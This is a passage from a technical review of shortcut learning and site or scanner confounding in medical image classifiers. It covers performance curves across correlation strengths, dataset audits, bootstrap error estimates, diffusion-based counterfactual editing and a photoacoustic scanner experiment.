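Whether a developer should want a flat curve depends on whether the disease causes the image or the image causes the label. To tell which, Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether editing the image first could have changed the label. Editing a photograph of a mole would not change the biopsy result, so the disease causes the image, but it could change a dermatologist's verdict of "suspicious", so the image causes that label. Labels taken from radiology reports are harder to classify because the radiologist may also have seen blood tests. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) uses the term "anti-causal" for predicting an outcome from its effects, as a classifier does when it infers a disease from an image that the disease has altered.

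In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) call a model counterfactually invariant if its prediction for each case would stay the same had a nuisance attribute, one that should not influence the prediction, been different and everything else equal. For a brain scan, this would mean the same result for the same patient on the other hospital's scanner. Veitch and colleagues proved that in the anti-causal setting any such model satisfies separation. If the input causes the label instead, and a hidden common cause links the label to the nuisance, invariance requires predictions to be independent of the nuisance across all cases together, rather than within each diagnosis. A model generally can't meet both conditions, so a flat curve is a clearer goal for biopsy labels than for labels that a reader assigned by looking at the image.

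The same paper gives a reason to want invariance. Suppose the link between nuisance and diagnosis varies, as it does along a performance curve, while the causal relations and the share of diseased cases stay fixed. In the anti-causal setting, the invariant model that is best on the training data is then also the best invariant model for every other strength of the link. If the link is purely spurious and every site has both diseased and healthy patients, this model also has the lowest worst-case loss of any model. But separation alone doesn't guarantee invariance, because a scanner could raise the scores of half the patients and lower those of the other half without changing the overall spread of scores.

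Veitch and colleagues tested the theory on product reviews with BERT, a language model from 2018. In the anti-causal task, the model had to tell from the text whether a review was about clothing, and the researchers resampled the reviews to link clothing with negative sentiment. Accuracy fell sharply on test sets where the link was reversed. Training with a penalty for violating separation reduced this drop but somewhat lowered accuracy on the original mix. Penalizing violations of overall independence instead made the predictions more sensitive to swapped adjectives. The experiment used text rather than images, but it supports the claim that the right correction depends on the causal direction.

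None of this applies to an attribute that is a real risk factor. Jones and colleagues give the example of age and Alzheimer's disease, which will still be correlated in the clinic. Training a network to ignore age would worsen its predictions, and a developer might do better to give the network the patient's age along with the scan. A correlation between race and skin cancer that arises because some patients can't get to a dermatologist may not exist elsewhere. As a rule of thumb, Jones and colleagues suggest imagining the model in use in a setting without bias and asking whether the correlation would remain.

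### Why the best classifier may use the site

Even a pure nuisance variable is informative while it is correlated with the disease. In the invented example, the odds that a patient is ill, before anyone looks at the image, are 4 to 1 at A and 1 to 4 at B. The best possible classifier for this population multiplies those odds by the evidence in the image, so it needs less evidence to call a patient ill at A than at B.

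How much this helps depends on how well the image separates the two diagnoses. Suppose the disease-only classifier, which has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80, gives scores that follow two bell curves of equal width, one for each diagnosis. Choosing the best threshold for each site changes its sensitivity to 0.95 and its specificity to 0.51 at A, and its sensitivity to 0.51 and its specificity to 0.95 at B.

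| Test set | Phi | Disease-only | Best threshold for each site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Inverted | -0.6 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The second classifier has a slope of 0.22, but no classifier using the same disease evidence could do better on the population that produced the data. The two lines cross at a phi of about 0.32, so the slope is a disadvantage for balanced accuracy only if the correlation may fall below that point, for instance because hospital B opens a treatment ward or hospital A starts a screening programme. Patients at B might still object to the classifier before then, because it misses about half of those with the disease even on the aligned set.

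### Searching for the worst plausible change

The performance curve covers every strength of one correlation, including some that will not occur at any hospital. An alternative is to limit what can change and search within those limits for the worst case. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) describes a method that does this. The user lists the variables that may change and those that must stay fixed, and chooses a share of the population. The method then finds the subpopulation of that size on which the model has the highest average loss.

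Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022) object in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* that a sensible share is hard to choose. In their example, doctors order a laboratory test for 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones, and a model uses whether they ordered it. For any share below 27%, the worst subpopulation is one in which every healthy patient has the test and no sick patient does, which gives a phi of -1 that no clinic would produce.

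Thams and colleagues limit how far the log-odds of an attribute may move. In the invented case, 80% of diseased images come from A, which is odds of 4 to 1. A limit of 2 would let that share fall to about 35%. With the opposite change among healthy images, phi could fall from 0.6 to about -0.3, and the tester could disregard the rest of the curve. Thams and colleagues also show how to calculate the initial effect of a change from the original data. It is the covariance between the model's errors and the attribute among cases that have the same values for the attribute's causes. For a test that varies the link between site and diagnosis, this covariance equals the slope of balanced accuracy times a negative constant, so the two approaches give the same result for small changes, up to that constant.

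The search is more useful when many correlations may change together. Thams and colleagues trained a classifier to tell men from women in computer-generated faces and let 31 settings vary, such as how common baldness was among older women. With a limit of 2 on the combined change, the worst case their method found lowered accuracy from 0.91 to 0.87 on average. With a limit of 8, accuracy fell by 23%. They also searched for the worst case by reweighting the original images. For the changes picked this way, the estimated accuracy was 0.82 but the true accuracy was 0.89, which suggests that the search had picked combinations where the estimate was mostly noise. A tester who reweights one test set in many ways and reports the lowest result runs the same risk.

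Neither the performance curve nor the search can test an attribute nobody recorded, and Thams and colleagues warn that a small worst-case loss can create false confidence. They also note that a model built to withstand any change may be too cautious if only modest changes are plausible. In the invented example, a hospital group that was sure phi would stay above 0.32 would get higher balanced accuracy from the classifier that uses the site.

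### Detectable, useful and used

Three quantities are easy to confuse: how well a network can detect the site in the images, how much the site reveals about the diagnosis in a given data set, and how much a trained model uses the site. A shortcut requires all three, and the slope is evidence only about the third.

Souza, Wilms and colleagues (2023), in *Image-encoded biological and non-biological variables may be used as shortcuts*, tested whether a network could detect the acquisition site from a brain scan. They had collected 1,880 scans from 41 sites to classify Parkinson's disease, and they trained a network to name the site instead. It was right for 85% of scans, and adjusting the brightness of every scan to match a reference did not lower its accuracy. Maps of how far each brain had to stretch or shrink to fit a standard one contain no brightness information, but a network trained on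 them still reached 54%. When the researchers divided the scans at random into ten artificial sites, accuracy was about 10%, as expected from guessing. None of these networks diagnosed Parkinson's disease, so the study did not measure whether a diagnostic model uses the site.

*Data AUDIT* (2023) proposed screening data sets for both detectability and usefulness before anybody trains a diagnostic model. Drenkow and colleagues, at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, extended the idea in G-AUDIT. They measure usefulness, which they call utility, as the mutual information between attribute and diagnosis, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. This requires only the labels and the patient records. For detectability, they train a network to predict the attribute from the image and measure the mutual information between its predictions and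 the true attribute. When the disease causes the image, they train a separate network for each diagnosis, because a single network could guess that a scan came from hospital A by recognising the disease.

They applied the audit to a public collection of 25,331 skin lesion images, using cancer as the disease label. The analysis excluded images with missing records.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
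|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Skin colour was moderately detectable but had no utility, so using it would not have helped a network in this collection. Age had some utility but was hard to detect. The year and the original image size were high on both measures, even though the researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions. The researchers think these two attributes are proxies for the camera or the clinic.

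The utility figures are small, but a utility of 0.05 corresponds to a phi of about 0.26 for two equally large sites and equal numbers of diseased and healthy patients overall. The comparison is loose because a year or an image size has many possible values. To estimate the possible damage, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial marker to the images, varied its utility in training, and tested the networks on images where the marker always pointed to the wrong diagnosis. When the marker's utility matched that of the real attributes, AUROC was about 0.2 lower on these images than on images where the marker kept its training relationship to the diagnosis. This drop is an approximate upper limit because the test assumes that the marker is always detectable and that the correlation reverses completely. The experiment doesn't establish that any particular skin cancer model uses the camera. The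 audit also can't show whether an attribute is legitimate. A real risk factor may rank high on both measures, and Drenkow and colleagues leave that judgement to medical experts.

Other tools examine the trained network but do not measure its use of the attribute. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) combined more than 20 detection methods in one software package, *ShortKit-ML*. Most of their tests use embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network calculates for each image before its final layer. They define a shortcut as information about the attribute that remains in the embeddings after allowing for the diagnosis, which is close to G-AUDIT's detectability.

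The methods often disagreed. On artificial embeddings with no shortcut in them, three methods reported one every time, and the researchers eliminated the false positives only by requiring at least 7 of 12 methods to agree. On chest X-rays from one public collection, between 6 and 8 of 13 methods flagged the patient's sex in each of seven networks. Without the three unreliable methods, the count was 3 to 5 of 10, and in a second collection it was 2 or 3. Cajas and colleagues conclude that the networks encode sex. This fits the earlier finding that networks can identify sex from an X-ray, but the method counts are weak evidence for their conclusion. Even if a network encodes sex in its embeddings, it may not use that information. If its final layer gives the information no weight, changing the correlation between sex and disease would not change its performance.

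## Small and empty groups of test cases

The precision of a performance curve's estimated slope depends mostly on the rarest kinds of images. If site and diagnosis are strongly correlated in a collection, few of its images go against the correlation. In the invented example, only 400 of the 2,000 images show healthy patients from site A or diseased patients from site B, yet the slope depends as much on these two groups as on the other two.

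### The standard error of the slope

The standard error of an estimate is its typical distance from the value that an unlimited number of patients would give. For a proportion p measured on n patients, the squared standard error is p(1 − p)/n. The slope of balanced accuracy combines four such proportions, one from each group, and divides the result by 4. Because the groups contain different patients, their errors are independent and the squares add up, even where the formula subtracts one proportion from another. This gives

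standard error of the slope = 1/4 × √(sum over the four groups of p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of the group that the model classifies correctly.

The photoacoustic study by Bender and colleagues tested 16 people in each of four groups. If a model is right for 75% of each group, the variance of each group's accuracy is 0.75 × 0.25/16, or 0.0117. The four variances sum to 0.047, and the standard error of the average accuracy across groups is the square root of that sum divided by four, or 0.054. The same calculation gives 0.012 for all 2,000 images in the invented case, which has groups of 800, 200, 200 and 800.

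A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate, so it is roughly ±0.11 with 64 people and ±0.024 with 2,000. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, the true slope must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero, which is 0.15 with 64 people and 0.034 with 2,000. A test on 64 people would therefore detect the mixed classifier's slope of 0.15 about 80% of the time, and would miss the classifier with a slope of 0.125 about one time in three.

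The formula also shows how many patients a tester needs. The table again assumes that the model is right for 75% of each group.

| Slope to detect | Fall in balanced accuracy from phi 0.6 to -0.6 | Patients needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.18 | 17 |
| 0.10 | 0.12 | 37 |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 147 |
| 0.02 | 0.024 | 919 |

Adding images to the common groups hardly improves the precision of the slope estimate. In the invented collection, the two rare groups account for 80% of the squared standard error. Doubling both common groups would take 1,600 more images and lower the standard error from 0.0121 to 0.0115. Doubling both rare groups would take 400 more images and lower it to 0.0094. In a more lopsided collection, with groups of 990, 10, 10 and 990, the 2,000 images give about as precise an estimate of the slope as 80 images divided equally among the four groups.

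### What subsampling discards

A single subsample is less precise than reweighting because it leaves out usable images. A tester can compare the two through the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted images that would give the same precision as the weighted ones:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The test half of the invented case has 800 common and 200 rare images. For a target phi of 0, each common image gets a weight of 0.625 and each rare image a weight of 2.5. Over all images, the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares to 1,562.5, so the effective sample size is 1,000² / 1,562.5 = 640. A balanced subsample has only 400 images.

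The table gives both figures for four target values, along with two measures of error for a classifier that labels 75% of each group correctly. The spread is the standard deviation of balanced accuracy across repeated subsamples of the largest possible size.

| Test phi | Images in one subsample | Effective sample size with reweighting | Standard error with reweighting | Spread between subsamples |
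|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.014 | 0 |
| 0 | 400 | 640 | 0.017 | 0.013 |
| -0.6 | 250 | 308 | 0.025 | 0.012 |
| -1 | 200 | 200 | 0.031 | 0 |

Reweighting's gain in precision over a single subsample is largest near the balanced set and disappears at a phi of -1, where both methods use only the 200 rare images. Averaging over many subsamples recovers the precision of reweighting because every common image appears in some of them.

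### Repeated draws and the bootstrap

The last column shows how much the spread between draws understates the uncertainty. At a phi of -0.6, the spread is less than half the real standard error, and at -1 it is zero, although the real uncertainty is greatest there. Dividing the spread by the square root of the number of draws understates the uncertainty even more. With 1,000 draws, the apparent error at a phi of -0.6 would be 0.0004. Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues (2022), in *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models*, warn that under a strong correlation the procedure may pick the same test cases every time, which leaves effectively one test set.

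Oversampling, which copies rare cases until the groups are equal, has a similar drawback. *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* compared it with undersampling and regression as ways to correct for sex and recruitment site. In a test set, including each rare image four times is equivalent to giving it a weight of 4. If the tester then counts the copies as separate patients, the 1,000 test images become 1,600, and the standard error of balanced accuracy at a phi of 0 appears to be 0.011 instead of 0.017.

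A bootstrap stratified by group avoids these errors. It simulates collecting a new test set by drawing patients with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all.

1. From each of the four groups, draw as many patients as the group contains, with replacement.
2. Calculate the model's four results on the drawn patients, and from them the curve and its slope.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times.
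4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the slopes as the confidence interval.

The bootstrap redraws the rare cases in each round, so the interval reflects how few there are. Drawing within each group keeps the group sizes fixed. If the tester drew from all patients together, a group of three would be missing from about 5% of the rounds. When patients have several images each, the tester draws patients and keeps each patient's images together. The bootstrap also works for AUROC, where the variance formula p(1 − p)/n is not valid because the same image appears in many pairs.

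The bootstrap can't show variation that the sample doesn't contain. If a model is right for all 16 patients in a group, every bootstrap round gives a sensitivity of 1, and the standard error formula gives zero for that group. An exact confidence interval for 16 correct out of 16 extends down to 0.79. When groups are very small, the tester therefore needs an exact interval for each group as well as the bootstrap interval for the slope. Neither interval covers the differences between networks trained separately on the same data, which the tester can measure only by training again.

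### Bias from choosing which cases to keep

Subsampling can also bias the result. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, trained a program to tell men from women by their brain scans. To remove the influence of brain size, they reduced the 217 participants to subsets of 117 for one kind of scan and 131 for another, in which the correlation between sex and brain size was no longer significant. Performance often stayed about the same or rose, although it should have fallen because brain size alone predicted sex well and the program had fewer people to learn from.

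To find out why, the researchers simulated 1,000 data sets and examined the one in which subsampling raised accuracy most, from 0.589 to 0.801. The program misclassified 75% of the cases that subsampling removed and 20% of those it kept. Since this was the most extreme of 1,000 data sets, the figures illustrate the mechanism but are weak evidence of its usual size. In the real scans, too, the program did better on the people who remained than on those who were dropped.

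Snoek and colleagues concluded that subsampling is an inappropriate way to control for confounds. They preferred to subtract the confound's estimated effect from the scans, estimating that effect separately on each training fold. For measuring accuracy, Chyzhyk and colleagues instead recommend subsampling the test set and training on the remaining data.

The objection is weaker when the model is already trained and the attribute is yes-or-no, such as site. Drawing cases at random within each of the four groups does not change the expected sensitivity or specificity. Snoek and colleagues selected on a continuous measurement that was itself related to the scans, so the people who remained were not a random sample of the men or of the women. Resampling by age carries the same risk. A tester can check for this by also running the model on the dropped cases and comparing its error rates on kept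 and dropped cases within each diagnosis.

### When a group is empty

If hospital A supplied no healthy patients, no resampling method can produce an inverted test set, because there are no such cases to draw or reweight. The model's specificity at A is then unknown and could be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose sensitivity is 0.90 at A and 0.70 at B, and specificity at B is 0.90. The slope is then (1.1 − specificity at A)/4, which lies between 0.025 and 0.275, so the data are consistent with anything from almost no reliance on the site to heavy reliance.

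A test set with two empty groups is even less informative. When all diseased images come from one source and all healthy ones from another, as in some COVID-19 collections, phi can only be 1. A classifier with sensitivity and specificity of 0.99 on such data could have any slope from about 0 to 0.495.

If a hospital can supply a modest number of real cases from the missing group, they are the best remedy and would narrow the range. Otherwise, a tester can make substitutes by editing existing images, but this is no longer resampling, and the result depends on the quality of the edits.

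### Removing the disease and keeping the site

One way to fill the group of healthy patients at A is to take images of diseased patients from A and edit out the disease. Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues did this in *RadEdit* (2024) with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images and can therefore build a realistic image from noise step by step. They trained it on 487,680 chest X-rays with matching text. To edit an image, they convert it to noise, and the model rebuilds it under a prompt that radiologists use for a normal chest X-ray. One mask marks the region to change, and a second marks what must stay the same, such as a chest drain.

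In the first experiment, all COVID-19 cases came from BIMCV and all negative images from MIMIC-CXR. A classifier trained on this mix correctly labeled 99.1% of a real test set with the same split. The researchers then removed the signs of COVID-19 from BIMCV images, leaving everything outside the diseased region in place, including the site's text markers. This filled the empty group of BIMCV negatives with 2,774 images, and the classifier called only 5.5% of them negative. If its sensitivity on BIMCV and specificity on MIMIC-CXR were both 0.99, the slope of its accuracy against the site-label correlation is between 0.23 and 0.48. The slope can't be narrowed further because the other empty group, diseased patients in MIMIC-CXR, still has no images.

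The edited images might have retained some visible disease, which would also explain the result. As a control, the researchers trained a second classifier on positive and negative images that both came from BIMCV. It classified 74.4% of the real test set and 76.0% of the edited images correctly, so it did not generally detect disease in the edited ones. These figures are only roughly comparable because the real test set includes both diseased and healthy patients, while the edited images should all be negative. Running the first classifier on BIMCV's real negative images would be a more direct check.

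The second experiment concerned a rare group in CANDID-PTX, a collection for detecting pneumothorax. In this collection, 1% of the images show a chest drain without a pneumothorax, and the real test set had 16 of them. Editing out the pneumothorax while keeping the drain produced 628 more. A classifier trained on this collection correctly classified 93.3% of the ordinary test set but only 17.9% of the edited images. A control classifier, which had also learned to outline the pneumothorax in a different collection, scored 93.7% and 81.7%.

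A specificity of 0.18 would have a 95% interval of roughly ±0.19 with 16 real cases and ±0.03 with 628 edited images. The narrower interval accounts only for sampling variation, not for errors in the edits. The 16 real cases are still useful as a check, because the classifier should be right for about three of them if the edits are sound.

Pérez-García and colleagues also showed that an earlier method, which used a text prompt without masks, removed the chest drain along with the pneumothorax, because the two usually occur together in the data that trained the diffusion model. It also altered the markers that distinguish left from right. When the researchers used it to add fluid to healthy lungs, it shifted the outline of the lungs. After these edits, the outlines traced by a separate program matched the true ones with a score of 80.1 out of 100, compared with 93.9 after RadEdit and 95.5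 on the original images.

Masks reduce the problem, but someone has to draw them, and they can fail when structures overlap in a flat X-ray. The researchers used an automatic score to discard poor edits, but they acknowledge that the score may be biased and does not detect the faults of the older methods. They also caution that a drop in performance on edited images may reflect poor edits and does not necessarily predict performance in a clinic.

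### Changing the attribute and keeping the diagnosis

The alternative is to edit the attribute and keep the disease unchanged. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) presents FastDiME, which adds or removes a pacemaker, a chest drain or a ruler. A second classifier, trained to recognise the object, steers the diffusion model towards an image with or without it. FastDiME automatically computes a mask from the pixels that change most and restores the rest of the image.

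For each object, the researchers trained three diagnostic classifiers, one each on sets where 100%, 75% and 50% of the diseased images contained it. They tested each classifier on real images with the same correlation as in training, on a balanced set, and on a copy of the balanced set in which FastDiME had added or removed the object. The last column gives the average size of the resulting change in the classifier's score, which runs from 0 to 1.

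| Diagnosis and object | Diseased training images with the object | AUROC, same correlation | AUROC, balanced | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 100% | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| | 75% | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.15 |
| | 50% | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Pneumothorax, chest drain | 100% | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| | 75% | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| | 50% | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.03 |
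| Skin cancer, ruler | 100% | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| | 75% | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| | 50% | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.09 |

The two kinds of test give the same ranking: the stronger the correlation in training, the more AUROC drops on the balanced set and the more scores move after an edit. But scores also move after balanced training, by 0.12 for pacemakers, which is nearly as much as after training on the 75% mix. The direction of the change distinguishes balanced training from the 75% mix better. Removing a pacemaker lowered the score by an average of 0.40 after training on the 100% mix and 0.14 after the 75% mix, but changed it by only 0.01 after balanced training. Much of the 0.12 therefore looks like scores shifting up and down from small side effects of the editing, although the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

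Resampling can't separate two attributes that always occur together, such as a pacemaker and a particular text marker. Weng and colleagues argue that adding or removing only the pacemaker in an image can separate them, provided that the edit changes nothing else. That condition may not hold, because a diffusion model that has learned to associate pacemakers with enlarged hearts may shrink the heart when it removes the pacemaker. To limit this, they trained the steering classifier on diseased images only, but they report that some edits still changed more than the target.

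Editing inside a small mask works better for a pacemaker than for a hospital's signature, which is usually spread over the whole image. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no mask and can change features such as the direction of the X-ray beam. The study used separate classifiers to check each edit. After the method changed the beam direction, the classifiers detected the new direction in 99.6% of images and the patient's original sex in 94.8%, but their results for fluid around the lung matched the original label in only 72.6%. Some of these mismatches may be the classifier's own errors, but a tester can't assume that an edit to the whole image preserves the diagnosis.

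### Editing the network's internal values

Vigneshwaran, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Shortcut Utilization in Deep Learning Disease Classification through Counterfactual Analysis*, avoid the need for realistic pictures by editing the network's embeddings, the numbers in its penultimate layer. They trained a generative model to estimate what these numbers would be without the information about an attribute, then measured diagnostic performance again. On brain scans of 835 people from nine sites, 426 of whom had Parkinson's disease, removing site information lowered AUROC from 0.74 to 0.65. Removing sex information changed it by only 0.004.

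They conclude that the network used the site as a shortcut and did not use sex. This goes further than Souza and colleagues, who tested only whether a network can detect the site. The drop of 0.09 could overstate the effect of the shortcut if the hospitals' patients differed in how advanced their disease was, because removing site information would then also remove real signs of Parkinson's. The method also requires access to the network's internal values, which a hospital that buys a finished product may not have.

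## Experiments that set the correlation by hand

Researchers can resample the training data as well as the test data. They draw several training sets, each with a different known phi, train a network on each, and measure every network's performance curve on the same test patients. This shows how the slope of the curve depends on the correlation in the training data. The network trained at a phi of 0 serves as the control described earlier.

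### Two scanners of the same model

The most complete experiment of this kind is the 2026 photoacoustic study by Bender and colleagues. In photoacoustic imaging, short laser pulses make tissue give off ultrasound, and the scanner turns the sound into a map of where the tissue absorbs light. How blood absorbs light depends on how much oxygen it carries, so the method may help diagnose peripheral artery disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce blood flow to the legs.

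The researchers used calf images of 295 people from the University Hospital in Erlangen, 142 healthy and 153 with the disease. The images came from two scanners of the same commercial model. The paper lists 67 healthy and 81 diseased people for scanner 1, and 73 and 71 for scanner 2. These add up to 292, three fewer than the stated total, but phi in the whole collection is only about 0.05 whichever scanner the missing three belong to. Because all four groups were large, the researchers could impose almost any correlation, which few multi-site collections allow.

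Scanner 1 had four broken sensors out of 256 and ring-shaped electrical noise. In scanner 2, 32 sensors responded slightly too early, and the skin appeared about 1.6 mm deeper in the images. The researchers wrote a five-step correction that realigned the early sensors, filtered the noise, averaged repeated frames, filled in the broken sensors from their neighbours and moved the skin to a standard depth. On a scale where 0 means no statistical dependence, the link between the images and the scanner fell from 0.440 to 0.189, while the link between the images and the disease barely changed (0.045 before, 0.043 after). This suggests that the correction did not remove much medical information, but the corrected images still carried more information about the scanner than about the disease.

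A network trained to identify the scanner from the corrected images reached an AUROC of 1.0 on the 64 test people. From a patch of 3 × 3 mm, about 1% of the image, it still reached 0.98 with all the laser wavelengths and 0.74 with one. The scanner's signature was therefore spread through the tissue, and cropping out the visibly noisy region above the skin could not remove it.

### Nine levels of correlation

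To find out whether a diagnostic network would use the signature, the researchers set aside the 64 test people, 16 from each group, and drew training sets from the other 231. Each training set had 96 people, 48 from each scanner and 48 with the disease. They varied only the correlation between scanner and diagnosis, using nine values of phi from -1 to 1. In this study, phi is positive when most of the diseased people come from scanner 1, so a phi of -0.5 means 12 diseased and 36 healthy people from scanner 1, and 36 diseased and 12 healthy people from scanner 2. For each value, the researchers drew five training sets, trained a network on each and averaged the five networks' scores.

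In their online supplement, Bender, Knopp and colleagues report AUROC and balanced accuracy for all 81 pairs of training phi and test phi. The table below summarizes these results. Each slope is calculated from the two endpoints of its balanced accuracy line.

| Training phi | AUROC, aligned | AUROC, balanced | AUROC, inverted | Slope of balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
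| -0.75 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| -0.5 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| -0.25 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The aligned column shows the scores a developer would see after an ordinary random split. These scores rise as the correlation gets stronger, while performance on the balanced test set mostly falls. A developer whose data had a phi of 0.75 would report an AUROC of 0.94 but have a worse diagnostic tool than one who reported 0.77 from balanced data.

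As the test phi goes from -1 to 1, the AUROC of the networks trained at -0.5 falls from 0.94 to 0.34. The networks trained at 0 stay between 0.75 and 0.78. Their slope of 0.05 means that they did slightly better when the diseased people came from scanner 1. Their training data had no correlation for this slope to align with, and with 16 people in each group, a slope of that size could easily arise by chance.

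The control curve's flatness is the main reason to attribute the other slopes to the training correlation, because differences between the two scanners' patients or labels would have made this curve slope too.

### Checking the formulas against the grid

The paper reports the sensitivity and specificity gaps for two of the nine settings, so a reader can check the slope formula on real data. For the networks trained at -0.5, sensitivity was 0.31 lower on scanner 1 than on scanner 2, and specificity was 0.50 higher. With gaps measured as scanner 1 minus scanner 2, the formula gives a slope of (-0.31 - 0.50)/4, or about -0.20. It therefore predicts that balanced accuracy will fall by about 0.405 as test phi goes from -1 to 1, and in the grid it falls from 0.81 to 0.41. For the networks trained at 0, the sensitivity gap was 0.13 and the specificity gap was -0.07. The formula predicts a rise of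 0.10, and balanced accuracy in the grid rises from 0.72 to 0.82.

The AUROC formula also holds. Three cells of a row determine the quadratic curve, and for training at -0.5 the values at test phis of -1, 0 and 1 give

AUROC = 0.68 - 0.30 × phi - 0.04 × phi²

This gives 0.82 at a test phi of -0.5 and 0.52 at 0.5, matching the published figures. The match is expected because the researchers calculated the whole grid exactly, but it confirms that the published numbers are consistent with one another.

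The same algebra also gives the average within-scanner AUROC, which the paper does not discuss. At a test phi of 1 or -1, AUROC compares diseased people from one scanner with healthy people from the other. At a phi of 0, it is the mean of all four pairwise AUROCs. Multiplying that mean by four and subtracting the AUROCs at 1 and -1 therefore leaves the sum of the two within-scanner AUROCs. For the model trained at a phi of -0.5, this is 4 × 0.68 - 0.94 - 0.34 = 1.44, or an average of about 0.72 per scanner. For the model trained at 0, the average is about 0.78.

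Across the nine settings, the mean within-scanner AUROC stays between 0.72 and 0.78, except for training at a phi of -1, where it is 0.50. Most of the networks still ranked the patients of one scanner almost as well as the control did. The correlation changed the level of the scores, raising them for one scanner and lowering them for the other. Bender and colleagues conclude that the networks trained at a phi of 1 based their predictions solely on the scanner. That is true of the networks' yes-or-no diagnoses, but within a scanner their scores still ranked diseased people above healthy ones with an AUROC of about 0.72. This estimate is rough, with a confidence interval of about 0.60 to 0.84, because each scanner has only 16 diseased and 16 healthy people in the test set.

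A tester who calculated AUROC separately for each scanner would therefore have found little wrong with these networks, even though a network trained at 0.75 gets most diagnoses wrong on a test set where the correlation is strongly inverted.

### How early the slope appears

Bender and colleagues say that the bias was already evident at a training phi of 0.25. This is a mild correlation, with 30 of the 48 diseased people in the training set coming from one scanner and 18 from the other. AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.59 across the range of test phi after training at -0.25, and from 0.87 to 0.58 in the opposite direction after training at 0.25. The two ends of each curve use different people, so their errors are independent, and each fall is about 2.4 standard errors, judging by the width of the published intervals. The result is probably not due to chance, especially as the curve tilted the expected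 way in both cases. The evidence is weaker in balanced accuracy, where the fall after training at -0.25 is only about one standard error.

Correlations of this size can arise unintentionally. Bender and colleagues mention differences in recruitment between sites and chance in small data sets. If a study assigned 30 patients to two scanners at random, phi would be at least 0.25 in either direction about one time in six.

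They also warn that using a single scanner does not rule out shortcuts, because sensors degrade, technicians replace parts and manufacturers update software. If a study recruits its patients in one year and its healthy volunteers in the next, a model can use changes in the scanner as a shortcut, just as it could use differences between two scanners.

### Limits of the photoacoustic study

The two units were different versions of the same model. Scanner 2 carried the European CE mark and scanner 1 did not, and the newer hardware had better shielding against electrical noise. Part of the signature may therefore come from the version rather than the individual machine. The researchers recommend repeating the experiment with two identical units. They also used only one method of turning sound into images, and another method might leave a weaker signature.

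The training settings, such as the learning rate, may have favoured the control. The researchers ran 100 trials to find the best settings at a phi of 0 and then used those settings at every other phi. A developer with skewed data would tune the network on those data and might get a somewhat different result.

Heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, support the shortcut explanation. After balanced training, the networks relied mainly on the centre of the image, where doctors would expect the disease to show. As the training correlation grew, the highlighted regions shifted towards deep tissue and the area above the skin. At a phi of -1, they formed an arc that matches the known electrical noise.

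The evidence for other kinds of network is weaker than it looks. The main experiments used EfficientNetV2, a convolutional network, which builds its features from small neighbourhoods of pixels. The paper reports that SwinV2, a transformer, gave consistent results. But the supplement's two grids for SwinV2 are identical to the EfficientNetV2 grids in every cell, including the confidence intervals. Two separately trained networks would not agree to two decimals in 162 places, so the supplement probably prints one network's results twice. A separate plot of the sensitivity and specificity gaps shows the reported pattern for SwinV2, but its slopes can't be calculated without a reliable grid.

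### Sex and arterial disease

Largely the same group had earlier studied the same question for patient sex in *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models for photoacoustic tomography* (Knopp, Bender and colleagues, 2025). They used calf images of 147 people from two of the clinical studies that also supplied the scanner experiment, so the two papers probably share patients. They set the correlation between sex and disease through the prevalence ratio, the share of men with the disease divided by the share of women with it. In their balanced design, ratios of 1, 2 and 5 correspond to a training phi of 0, 0.33 and 0.67. At the most extreme setting, every diseased person was male and every healthy person female, which is a phi of 1.

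Sex was much harder to detect than the scanner. A network detected sex with an AUROC of 0.75, close to the 0.79 that another network reached for the disease. Both intervals are very wide (0.52 to 0.94 for sex) because each test sample had only 24 people. The sex network passed one independent check on 30 healthy volunteers, reaching an AUROC of 0.81 on calf images and 0.68 to 0.70 on images of forearms and necks, body parts it had not been trained on.

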